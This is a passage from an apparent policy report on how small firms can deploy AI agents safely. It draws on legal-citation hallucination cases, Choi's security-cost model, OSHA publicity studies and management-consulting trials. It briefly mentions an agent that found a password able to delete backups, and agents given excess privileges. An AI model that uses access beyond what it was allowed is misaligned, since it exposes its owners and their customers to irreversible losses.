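If one control fails to prevent an action, another often can. At the wholesaler, a payment to a fraudster fails if the agent's account can't make payments, or if the bookkeeper phones the supplier first. Finding and repairing a mistake takes several steps, all of which have to work. The system has to log the mistake, somebody has to read the log and recognise the problem, that person needs the authority to stop the agent, and restoring from the backup has to work. A lagging firm can probably copy much of the prevention, but it will do worse at finding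 and repairing the mistakes that get through.

### Knowing what to write down

The three conditions in the Hong Kong instructions fit in one sentence, but someone had to know them. In a real firm of that size, the only person who knows them might be a consultant who comes in twice a month. Outsiders can partly solve this problem, because firms with the same licence face many of the same rules, and a regulator or trade association could write the sentence once for all of them. That would not help with rules specific to one firm, such as the wholesaler's trade discount.

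The sentence also has to stay true. Suppose the wholesaler opens an online shop for home cooks. In many countries, a firm needs their consent before sending them marketing emails. The owner's one-page statement of purpose doesn't mention consent because it was written when every customer was a restaurant or hotel. The agent follows the page and breaks the law by emailing home cooks without their consent, and nothing in the logs looks wrong.

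Growing volume can also make a control out of date. Spotify's AI-assisted programmers more than doubled the number of code changes they merged each month, which led the company to review its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse bad releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify noticed the increase because it counts code changes. If the wholesaler's agent starts drafting twice as many invoices, the accounts clerk may well keep checking 20 a week. That sample is as likely as before to reveal a given error rate, but twice as many customers will receive a wrong invoice before it does.

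Even good, up-to-date rules need someone to carry them out, and a leading law firm has already failed to follow its own AI rules.

### Whether better models make it easier

Srinivasan and colleagues found that the gap between a team of agents and a single agent did not shrink steadily as models became more capable. On the sepsis task, teams built on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, fell furthest behind a single agent, while teams built on the weaker Sonnet 4.6 were about one point behind. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A more capable agent should need less explicit instruction. It might notice that a wealth manager can't email everyone in its database, or ask about home cooks before the owner has thought of them. But given these results, a firm can't assume that a newer model will be safer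 in its own arrangement of agents.

Firms may also respond to a better model by giving it more to do. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, analyses this with an economic model. A firm chooses how widely to use AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the benefit of using AI, which is larger if the AI is more capable (θ) or the firm has reorganised its work to take advantage of it (μ). The second is the cost of fitting AI into the firm, which grows faster than use. The third is the expected loss from a security breach. The probability of a breach, α/(α + d), rises with use and falls with security spending. The damage, λαθ, is larger if the firm is bad at containing a breach (high λ). The last term is the security spending.

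The important assumption is that damage depends on θ. The model covers firms that, before their controls are ready, give a more capable system wider access and more power to act because the most valuable uses require it. Choi does not claim that capable AI is more harmful in itself.

If the firm chooses the best security spending for each level of use, its most profitable level of use is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), as long as λθ is at least 1 and the result is positive. Greater capability (a higher θ) raises both the benefit of use and the cost of security. While θ is below λ, the cost grows faster, so the firm responds to better AI by using less of it, which Choi calls the deployment paradox. Use rises again once θ exceeds λ, because the benefit then grows faster.

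With μ set at 6 and other numbers also invented for illustration, the most profitable levels of use are:

| Capability (θ) | Poor containment (λ = 4) | Good containment (λ = 1) | Poor containment, but the AI's authority stays at its original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 10 | 12 |

The firm with weak controls in the second column holds back as AI improves because it knows how weak those controls are. Suppose its owner wrongly believes that containment is good, and so chooses the levels of use in the third column and the security spending to match. As capability rises from 1 to 9, the expected loss from breaches rises from 24 to 120, whereas it would rise from 8 to 24 if the owner judged the firm correctly. On these numbers, the extra loss caused by the misjudgement grows sixfold, from 16 to 96. Part of the loss from breaches may fall on customers,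 in which case even an owner who judges the controls correctly has too little reason to hold back.

Such misjudgements are probably common, given how inaccurately managers in the World Management Survey rated their own firms. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than they needed, and only 22% applied access controls consistently. As Choi acknowledges, this does not show that firms give more authority to more capable models. One hint that they do comes from programming, where experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals about twice as often as beginners.

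The last column of the table suggests a rule that takes little skill to follow, which is to keep the agent's permissions the same when the model improves. The owner then doesn't need to estimate how well the firm would contain a breach. But the table overstates the rule's benefits because it assumes that the agent becomes just as useful without the extra access. At the wholesaler, an agent that can only draft invoices will save less time than one that can also pay suppliers, and the owner will feel that difference more each time the agent gets better.

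## Whether one firm's public failure teaches the others

An owner who waits for the firm's own agent to fail learns late, after the firm has been harmed. Optimists expect careless firms to learn from other firms' failures instead, once enough of them make the news. The best test of this so far comes from lawyers. Since 2023, hundreds of them have filed court documents citing decisions that an AI system made up. Most used a chatbot or a research tool rather than an agent, and they could have avoided the mistake simply by looking up each case and reading it. Opponents have a reason to look for fake citations, judges describe them in public orders, and the lawyers responsible can lose money, clients and sometimes the right to practise. If other lawyers don't learn under these conditions, a catering wholesaler is unlikely to learn from agent failures that mostly stay private.

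### Three years of warnings

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers represented a man suing an airline over an injury. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged these, the two stood by them and filed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges named on the fake decisions. This account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin's online database of such decisions.

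News outlets around the world reported the story. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers", and calls that hope naive. In July 2024 the American Bar Association told lawyers to review AI output carefully before using it in court, and managers to set policies and supervise. Individual judges issued their own orders on AI, and lawyers could take courses on it. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

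Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin started collecting cases in April 2025 and had found 2,334 worldwide by late November 2026. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, so his count leaves out fakes that nobody noticed.

Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, counted the American entries in the database on 12 October. Of 1,492 decisions, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives a figure of 208 for 2025, taken from the database in July.

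The larger group, people without a lawyer, tells us little about how firms learn. They may represent themselves only once, with no colleagues or professional press to warn them. The lawyers' numbers are the relevant ones, and at first sight they look very bad.

### What the count can show

The number of published decisions is a product of three things:

decisions = AI-assisted filings × share containing an invented citation × share of those that a court catches and writes about

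Only the middle term measures whether lawyers are learning. Between 2024 and 2025 the count for lawyers rose about fifteenfold. If lawyers filed five times as many AI-assisted documents and courts caught three times as large a share of the fakes, the count would rise that much with lawyers exactly as careful as before. If AI-assisted filings rose tenfold instead, the same count would mean that the share with invented citations had halved. (These multiples are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.)

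The other two terms, AI use and detection, probably both rose. A Thomson Reuters survey found that 63% of lawyers had used AI at work but only 12% used it regularly, so regular use had plenty of room to grow. Detection has also become more rewarding. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. A California court refused to compensate a party that had failed to notice its opponent's fakes. Charlotin told NPR (2025) that there were very few cases before April 2025 and that new ones then appeared every day, but he also began looking for them that month.

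The count is tiny compared with the volume of litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Clio sells AI tools to lawyers and so has an interest in a low number, though it concedes that the count omits undetected fakes and that most filings may involve no AI. Charlotin himself thinks the problem is smaller than its publicity suggests.

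The worldwide count has recently begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. If he is right, suppliers fixed part of the problem for their customers, and the fall does not show that lawyers have started checking.

It is too early to be sure that lawyers are part of the fall, because those totals include people representing themselves. Langham counted 256 American decisions involving lawyers in 2026 up to 27 July, between eight and nine a week. Vaquill AI's count eleven weeks later was 105 higher, a slightly faster pace, although some of the added decisions may be older ones that Charlotin found late. Decisions also lag behind conduct, and many of this year's concern carelessness from last year. In one Oregon appeal, the opponents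 pointed out the fake citations in April 2025, and the court ruled in March 2026.

Models haven't improved steadily either. In Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, researchers gave several models the same hundred or so legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than those versions and invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.9343²⁰, if the errors are independent). GPT-5.1 is a year old, and current models may well do better.

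The errors are also changing. In February 2026 a federal appeals court observed that they now often involve false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These are harder to spot than a case that does not exist. In the California appeal, 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, but most of the cases were real. A lawyer who had learned from *Mata* to check that each case exists would have missed most of the fabricated quotations.

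### Lawyers who did it twice

Repeat offenders are better evidence about learning, because they would have known about the danger the second time. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases up to October 2025 that involved lawyers or paralegals. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days. Five is a small number, and some of those filings may have been under way before the first reprimand. Still, lawyers should learn more from their own reprimand than from a news story about a stranger.

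Judges have concluded that the penalties are too small. One court wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate", according to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). But judges, like the NCSC, see a skewed sample, because they mostly see the lawyers whom fines failed to deter.

The penalties are so uneven that a lawyer deciding whether to read the cases cited in a brief can't easily predict what a judge would do about a fake one. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 record a payment of more than a dollar, and half of those payments were $3,000 or less. In another 2026 ruling, a court declared that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse", but it fined the lawyer $1,000, ordered a three-hour course and still granted part of the motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). At the other extreme,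 an Oregon federal court charged $500 per fake case and $1,000 per fake quotation, which came to $110,204 with the opponents' fees.

### Whether small firms are worse

In Pfefferkorn's study, this seems to be a problem of small practices. The 114 cases involved 129 firms or offices, since some cases involved several. Solo practices made up 50.4% of them, and firms with 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

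One objection is that most American law practices are small. If half of all lawyers work alone and all lawyers are equally careless, half of the offenders will work alone too. Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the profession but doesn't calculate rates. The American Bar Foundation's 2005 count allows a rough comparison, although it is old and uses slightly different size bands. The table omits the two government offices in Pfefferkorn's sample.

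| Practice | Share of 127 private practices with tainted filings | Share of lawyers in private practice, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer working alone | 51% | about 49% |
| Small firm (up to 25 lawyers in the first column, 20 in the second) | 40% | about 26% |
| Larger firm | 9% | about 26% |

Solo lawyers appear roughly in proportion to their numbers, while small firms are overrepresented and larger firms underrepresented. Lawyers in solo and small practices combined were more than three times as likely to be involved as lawyers in larger firms.

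Even that gap may not reflect a difference in care. The right denominator is AI-assisted court filings, but no available figures break those down by firm size. Many lawyers in large firms negotiate contracts and never go to court, and those who do often work on one brief together. If lawyers in larger firms each account for less than a third as many filings as those in small firms, the gap disappears. Differences in detection could also distort the comparison in either direction. A large firm's opponents can usually afford to check its citations, but a solo lawyer suing an insurance company also faces a well-staffed defence, and 56% of Pfefferkorn's cases involved the plaintiff's side.

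*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) offers a comparison from science with a proper denominator. It audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and estimated that papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented references. These were especially common among small and early-career teams. So small law practices may well be worse at checking, perhaps because nobody else reads the draft. But small research teams may also use AI more, and the court data can't show which explanation holds for lawyers. The court data certainly don't show that small firms account for nine tenths of the carelessness.

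### Sullivan & Cromwell

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a large firm and among the most prestigious on Wall Street, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. The motion contained invented citations and misquoted authorities, some of them produced by AI. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the errors. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) describes the letter that the partner Andrew Dietderich sent to the judge nine days after the filing.

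The firm already had nearly everything an adviser would recommend. In mandatory training, lawyers were warned about invented citations and told to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently before anything left the firm. Dietderich admitted that people had not followed these rules and that the firm's ordinary citation check, which predates AI, had also missed the errors.

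A smaller firm that wanted to imitate Sullivan & Cromwell in March 2026 would have copied the manual and the training course, because outsiders can see those parts. But the firm failed to open each cited case before filing an urgent motion. This is a problem for any plan to spread safe practice from leading firms to lagging ones. A firm's reputation is poor evidence that it is a leading adopter, and firms that imitate it can easily end up complying only on paper.

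*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer filed a correction after opponents complained of fabricated quotations. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which already had a policy on AI and had given training to over 200 staff. The judge made him pay $2,500 but imposed no penalty on the firm.

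One bad motion does not show how often Sullivan & Cromwell's checks fail, and a review of its other filings in the same matter found no further AI errors, only clerical ones. The firm's response is worth copying. Dietderich took personal responsibility, listed dozens of corrections, and telephoned the opposing lawyers to thank them. By contrast, many lawyers in Charlotin's database denied using AI or blamed a subordinate. Large firms may be better at handling an incident than at preventing one, which would fit the earlier finding that prevention needs less organisation than repair.

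Firms could also require a record of the check. One proposal in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) would require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. A supervisor could then quickly see whether the drafter had found the case. This is no guarantee, since the lawyers in *Mata* also filed copies.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

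Publicity has worked in other fields, and the best evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever safety violations led to a fine above a cutoff, generally $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

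Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff for press releases as a natural experiment. A factory fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If nearby employers in the same industry then improve more around the first factory than around the second, the publicity is the likely cause. The comparison is sound as long as inspectors don't adjust fines to trigger or avoid a release.

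Other workplaces complied substantially better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have had to carry out 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The ratio is so large partly because a press release costs almost nothing and reaches many employers at once, while an inspector visits one.

Johnson compared employers who were exposed to publicity with similar ones who weren't, but nobody has done this for lawyers, so the evidence can't show that shame works on factory owners and not on lawyers. *Mata* may have prevented thousands of fake citations that would otherwise be in the count. Because court filings are public, researchers could test for this effect by drawing a random sample from each year, checking every citation, and seeing whether the error rate falls faster in places where a judge has just punished a local lawyer.

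Publicity may have a weaker effect on AI deployment, though. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers cleaned up to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who can read the local paper and know whether their own factory has the same hazard. A law firm's clients seldom know whether anyone reads the cases cited in their brief. The American Economic Association notes in a summary of the study that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect even for workplace safety.

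The remedy differs as well. An employer who fits a guard to a dangerous machine has usually dealt with that hazard for years, but a lawyer has to check citations again in every brief. Publicity may prompt a one-off repair but do little to sustain a routine. Readers also have to see that the story applies to them. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) points out that the tools in Charlotin's database include Grammarly, so even automated proofreading carries some risk. A lawyer who thinks of Grammarly as a spellchecker may read about ChatGPT and feel safe.

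### Reporting AI failures in public

Failures of AI agents get much less useful publicity than either of these. When the wholesaler's agent misbills a café, no opposing lawyer is looking for the mistake and no judge will describe it. Public reporting could fill some of this gap, but the content of the reports matters more than their number. The headline "AI agent deletes company's data" makes an owner nervous, while a report that includes "The agent found a password that could delete the backups; check whether yours can reach one" gives the outside contractor a specific problem to look for and fix that afternoon. Such a fix is a one-off repair, the kind that publicity seems to encourage.

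Johnson's study also suggests sending reports to people who can act on them. For the wholesaler, that means the catering trade press, its accountant and customers such as the hotel chain, which could ask about the same weakness before renewing a contract. A national database that only researchers read would help them measure trends but do little to get reports to these people.

Naming firms is harder to get right because owners who expect publicity will be tempted not to report failures. OSHA didn't need employers to confess, since its inspectors found the violations, but most agent failures will come to light only if the deployer reports them. A reporting body could publish the lessons from voluntary reports and near misses without naming the firms, as aviation has long done. It could still name firms where an outsider discovered serious harm, or where the firm hid a failure it had a duty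 to report. Even then, small firms would need to trust the promise of anonymity, which takes time.

Another proposal in Lawyer Ex Machina's newsletter would require American courts to report AI-related sanctions to their central administrative office, to show how common the problem is. The world's main record of the problem now depends largely on Charlotin, who told Bloomberg Government that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much". If he stops, the number of recorded cases will fall even if lawyers' conduct doesn't improve. A publicly funded register would be more durable, and it should also include an estimate of how many firms use the same tools without an incident, which Charlotin's database can't provide.

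## Whether outside help improves weak firms

An owner who takes another firm's failure seriously after reading about it still has to work out what to change. Economists have tested whether outside advice helps by offering it to randomly chosen firms and comparing them with similar firms that did not get it. The results are more hopeful than the slow spread of good management would suggest. But these trials concerned ordinary management rather than AI agents, and most of the practices the firms learned made money for the owner. Many checks on an agent mainly protect other people, so an owner may understand them and still decline to use them.

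### The weaving firms of Mumbai

The best-known trial began near Mumbai in 2008 and was reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). Bloom, Eifert and colleagues recruited 17 family firms that wove cotton fabric. The firms were large, with about 270 employees on average, and 20 of their 28 plants took part. Consultants from an international company spent a month assessing each plant and recommended changes. In randomly chosen plants, they stayed another four months to help make the changes. They taught 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as maintaining machines before they break and tracking stock.

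The plants already kept plenty of records but made little use of them. Before the trial, 93% of the plants assigned to get the full help recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them. Firms could easily collect an AI agent's logs and make just as little use of them.

In the plants with full help, the share of the 38 practices in use rose by 38 percentage points. It rose by 12 points in the plants that got only the assessment, and did not change on average at more than 100 other plants nearby. Productivity rose by about 17% in the first year, because the plants wasted less fabric, held less stock and ran their looms for longer. Annual profits rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant. The consultants charged the researchers $75,000 for each plant with full help and put the market price at about $250,000,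 according to Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business support. Even at that price, the extra profit would have covered the fee in about nine months.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had passed up these gains mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of the practices, and others doubted that they would be profitable. Many directors stayed sceptical until the consultants tried the easiest changes in one part of the factory and showed that they worked.

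Competition had not driven out the badly run firms either. In a policy brief, Bloom (2011) blames 50% tariffs on Chinese imports, and courts so overloaded that owners could not safely let anyone outside the family run a plant. The best-managed firms therefore struggled to expand and take customers from the others.

### What remained in 2017

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to all 17 firms in January 2017 and measured what share of the 38 practices each plant was still using (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2018).

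| Help received | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and four months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Assessment only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The plants with full help lost 40% of their gain, or about 6% a year, a rate that halves a gain in roughly eleven years. The plants with only an assessment lost two thirds of a much smaller gain, at a rate that halves it in about five years. Some of this difference could be chance because there were so few plants, but a large change may also last longer because the practices support each other.

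When plants with full help dropped a practice, the reason was a new plant manager well over half the time. In other cases the directors had become busy with other business or had decided that the practice was not worth the trouble. Plants never dropped 14 of the 38 practices once they had adopted them, including recording defects by type and maintaining machines regularly. They were most likely to stop displaying written procedures and holding daily meetings about defects. Daily meetings with the production team mostly survived, probably because everyone notices when the machines stop.

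At the catering wholesaler, the agent's separate account would probably stay in place after a consultant left, since nobody has to do anything to keep it. The weekly check of 20 invoices would be at risk of lapsing as soon as the accounts clerk left. To keep the check going, a programme would have to return when the staff changed or get the clerk to train a successor.

The benefits lasted better than the practices. By 2017 the firms with full help ran more looms per worker than the comparison firms, and Bloom and colleagues estimate from this that their labour productivity was about 35% higher. These firms had also hired more consultants with their own money. But while every plant with full help had improved its practices by 2011, all of them had slipped back somewhat by 2017.

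The owners copied the practices to their other plants, which by 2017 used 47% of them, about as many as the plants where the consultants had worked. The practices hardly spread between firms. The comparison firms adopted a few practices from elsewhere in the industry, but the researchers found none that had learned from a firm in the programme. A hotel chain could therefore benefit greatly from advice to one of its hotels, but a government that advises one independent wholesaler can't expect the others to learn from it.

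### Cheaper advice

Few small firms could pay $250,000, or even $75,000. In *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2020) tested two cheaper kinds of help on 159 Colombian car parts makers, which had about 59 employees on average. All the firms received an assessment. A third then got 500 hours of individual consulting, which cost about $28,950 per firm. Another third got 408 hours of consulting in groups of three to eight firms from the same region, which cost about $10,500 per firm.

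Both kinds of help raised firms' use of good practices by 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with firms that received only the assessment. One advantage of groups was that a firm's production or finance staff could meet people who did the same job at other firms. How much a firm improved depended more on how much its whole group learned than on the group's best member, which suggests that firms worked things out together rather than simply copying that member.

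The group programme also did better over ten years. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia* reports that firms in the groups were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to survive than the comparison firms. Among the survivors, annual sales were 55% higher and profits 48% higher. *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) traces part of this growth to exports. The long-run effects of individual consulting were about half as large and could be due to chance. With 53 firms in each arm, the study is too small to show that groups work better, but they cost about a third as much and there is no sign that they work worse.

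*The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) studied much smaller firms in Mexico, with 14 employees on average. Of the 432 firms that applied, 150 were offered subsidised advice from a local consultant for four hours a week over a year. Productivity rose within a year, and over the following five years these firms employed 57% more people than the comparison firms. Consultants worked on different problems in different firms. Five of the eight firms described in detail had worked on who was responsible for what, which a firm also needs to settle before it lets an AI agent act.

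The employment figure is probably too high. Only 80 of the 150 firms accepted the offer, and the average gain of 5.7 workers is across all 150. If the offer did nothing for the firms that declined, the other 80 must have gained almost 11 workers each on average, enough to nearly double the size of a typical firm. The margin of error includes much smaller effects. Bruhn and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which individual consulting made very small businesses do worse at first and had no lasting effect. A four-person firm may not have time to act on much advice.

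Managers can also learn from each other without a consultant. Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, invited young firms in Nanchang, China, to join business groups. They put 1,500 firms into groups of about ten and told another 1,320 there was no room. The managers met monthly for a year, usually at one member's premises, where they toured the firm and talked for hours. Sales rose by 8.1% compared with the firms left out, and the difference lasted for at least a year after the meetings ended. Management scores also improved. The provincial authorities later extended the programme to another 5,000 firms, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Networking to Improve Business Performance in China*.

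To test whether managers shared information, Cai and Szeidl told some of them about a government grant and a savings product. Other managers in their groups became about 30 percentage points more likely to apply for each. News of the grant, which could help a rival's business, spread less in groups with more competitors, while news of the savings product, which was for the manager personally, spread equally well however many competitors a group had.

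Firms may readily share warnings about an agent's permissions, since these give rivals little advantage. Admitting that their own agent misbilled customers is more embarrassing, especially in front of a competitor. Grouping firms by the software they use may therefore work better than grouping them by trade. A wholesaler, a printer and a garage that use the same invoicing agent could discuss its settings without worrying about losing customers to each other.

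### Italian managers in America

The longest record comes from Italy. In the 1950s the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American factories and helped other firms buy American machines. Firms had applied from much larger regions when an unexpected budget cut in 1952 restricted the programme to five small provinces. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) compares applicants in those provinces with applicants excluded by the cut. The two groups had been very similar before the cut, although this was not a randomised trial.

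Productivity at firms that sent managers rose by 15% within a year and by 49.3% over 15 years, according to *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*, Giorcelli's own summary in Microeconomic Insights. After 15 years, 90% of these firms were still in business, compared with 68% of those that missed out. Firms that received only machines improved for about ten years and then levelled off. Firms that sent managers and also received machines gained more than the sum of the two separate effects. Machines alone mainly helped firms that were already productive, which is a reason not to give weak firms subsidised AI agents without help in running them.

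More than 90% of the firms that sent managers were still using the American practices 15 years later, a much better record than in India. One likely reason is that 88% of the managers who made the trip still worked for the same firm. But because these managers rarely changed firms and had no reason to explain their methods to competitors, other firms learned almost nothing from them.

### The firms that stay away

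All these programmes helped firms that wanted help. In Italy, firms that did not apply were smaller and less productive on average than those that did. In Nanchang, a sample of firms that did not apply had about 18 employees on average, half as many as firms in the trial. Price can also put firms off. In Mexico, most firms that turned down the advice said they could not afford the fee, even though the state paid 70% to 90% of the cost, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Boosting Firms’ Productivity in Mexico with Consulting Services*.

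Weak firms may gain the most from outside help once they take part. In Colombia, group consulting improved survival most among the firms that had been worst managed ten years earlier. In Italy, the trips helped firms that started with lower productivity the most.

Someone a weak firm already depends on may be able to bring it into a support programme. Colombian suppliers heard about the consulting programme partly through the vehicle makers that bought from them, including General Motors. A hotel chain could send its suppliers to a free course on running agents, which would be less trouble for both sides than another questionnaire. The wholesaler's accountant or bank could do the same, and they also deal with firms that have no large customers.

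### AI as the adviser

An AI system could give advice at any hour, for almost nothing, to business owners who would never hire a consultant. The first large test of this was discouraging. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to randomly chosen owners from a group of 640 in Kenya, who ran businesses such as food stalls, farms and car washes. On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

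The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to come from which suggestions they acted on. A struggling owner might get five ideas, two of them good and one that would lose money, and have no way to tell which is which. A human consultant who visits every week can steer the owner away from the bad one, or notice when it isn't working.

This result comes from a trial that ran from May to November 2023 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*), and today's models are far more capable. If they make fewer bad suggestions, owners have less to sort out, so the harm to weak businesses may well have shrunk or disappeared. Newer trials should show whether it has. The World Bank registered one with informal firms in Indonesia in May 2026 (AEA RCT Registry, *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms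 in Indonesia*, 2026), and Anderson et al. registered another in Kampala the following month (*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, 2026). Neither has published results, and both are about business performance rather than safety.

Advice on agent safety could also leave the owner far fewer decisions than open-ended business advice does. An AI adviser with read-only access to the settings of the wholesaler's agent could check them against a fixed list. It might then tell the owner that the agent can delete customer records and explain how to prevent this. Research on training also suggests that weak firms do best with simple instructions. Bruhn and colleagues cite a trial in which teaching rules of thumb had large effects on owners with little schooling and poor business practices, but not on more advanced businesses.

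### The cost of reaching 100,000 firms

The Mexican advice cost $57 an hour on average before the subsidy. Four hours a week for 52 weeks comes to $11,856 per firm, or about $1.19 billion for 100,000 firms. This estimate assumes 2008 Mexican prices, that all 100,000 firms accept and finish the programme, and that the cost per firm does not change with the programme's size. It excludes the cost of finding the firms and checking the consultants' work. In a rich country, where consultants charge several times as much, the total could be several billion dollars. If each firm paid 20% of the cost, as small enterprises did in Mexico, the government would pay about $950 million at the Mexican prices.

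The other trials give very different totals on the same assumptions.

| Kind of help | Cost per firm | Cost for 100,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consulting, India, at market price | $250,000 | $25 billion |
| Individual consulting, Colombia | $28,950 | $2.9 billion |
| Individual consulting, Mexico | $11,856 | $1.2 billion |
| Group consulting, Colombia | $10,500 | $1.05 billion |
| Managers' meetings, China, organising only | about $400 | $40 million |

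The last figure converts RMB 2,500 at the exchange rate of the time. Cai and Szeidl put the full cost at about RMB 117,000 per manager, which includes a day of the manager's time for each meeting. The average profit gain, about RMB 250,000 a year, was still more than twice that. The other rows leave out the time that the firms' own staff spent.

The supply of qualified consultants may be a tighter limit than money. At 208 hours each, 100,000 firms would need 20.8 million hours of advice in a year. If a consultant spends 1,500 hours a year with clients, that takes almost 14,000 consultants, and probably fewer people than that have run AI agents safely in a small business.

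Advice on agents alone should take much less time than advice on a whole business. If it takes 20 hours per firm at $150 an hour, reaching 100,000 firms would cost $300 million and take about 1,300 advisers. These numbers are guesses. The Indian trial is a reason not to cut the hours too far, since the plants that received only an assessment changed little and soon lost most of their gains.

### Extension centres, courses and self-assessment

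Governments could offer this advice through programmes they already run. For example, Congress created the US Manufacturing Extension Partnership in 1988 to help smaller manufacturers through a network of local centres. The centres' staff know how a small factory works, and they could add AI agents to the topics they already advise on. But the partnership serves manufacturers, so a wholesaler or a dental practice would need another source of advice.

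The UK's Help to Grow: Management is a 12-week business school course for leaders of firms with 5 to 249 employees. The government pays 90% of the cost and the firm pays the remaining £750, so 100,000 places would cost £750 million in total. Adding a session on agents would cost little more. The course brings together leaders from different firms, which seems to be what worked in Colombia and China. *Upgrading businesses for more and modern jobs*, from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, recommends structured programmes of this kind for small firms.

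The course's early evaluations relied mainly on what participants said about it. People who sign up for a management course are often planning changes anyway, and may credit the course for those changes. In Mexico and Colombia, researchers could compare the firms chosen for help with equally keen applicants that had not been chosen. The UK could make the same comparison in any region where more firms apply than the course can take.

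Self-assessment, such as the free online version of Australia's Responsible AI Index, is the cheapest option. The Indian plants that received only an assessment got a month of professional consulting, priced at $20,000 even after a discount, and a detailed list of recommendations. According to Innovation Growth Lab, they typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings or clearly defined responsibilities. An owner who fills in an online form will probably do less than these plants did.

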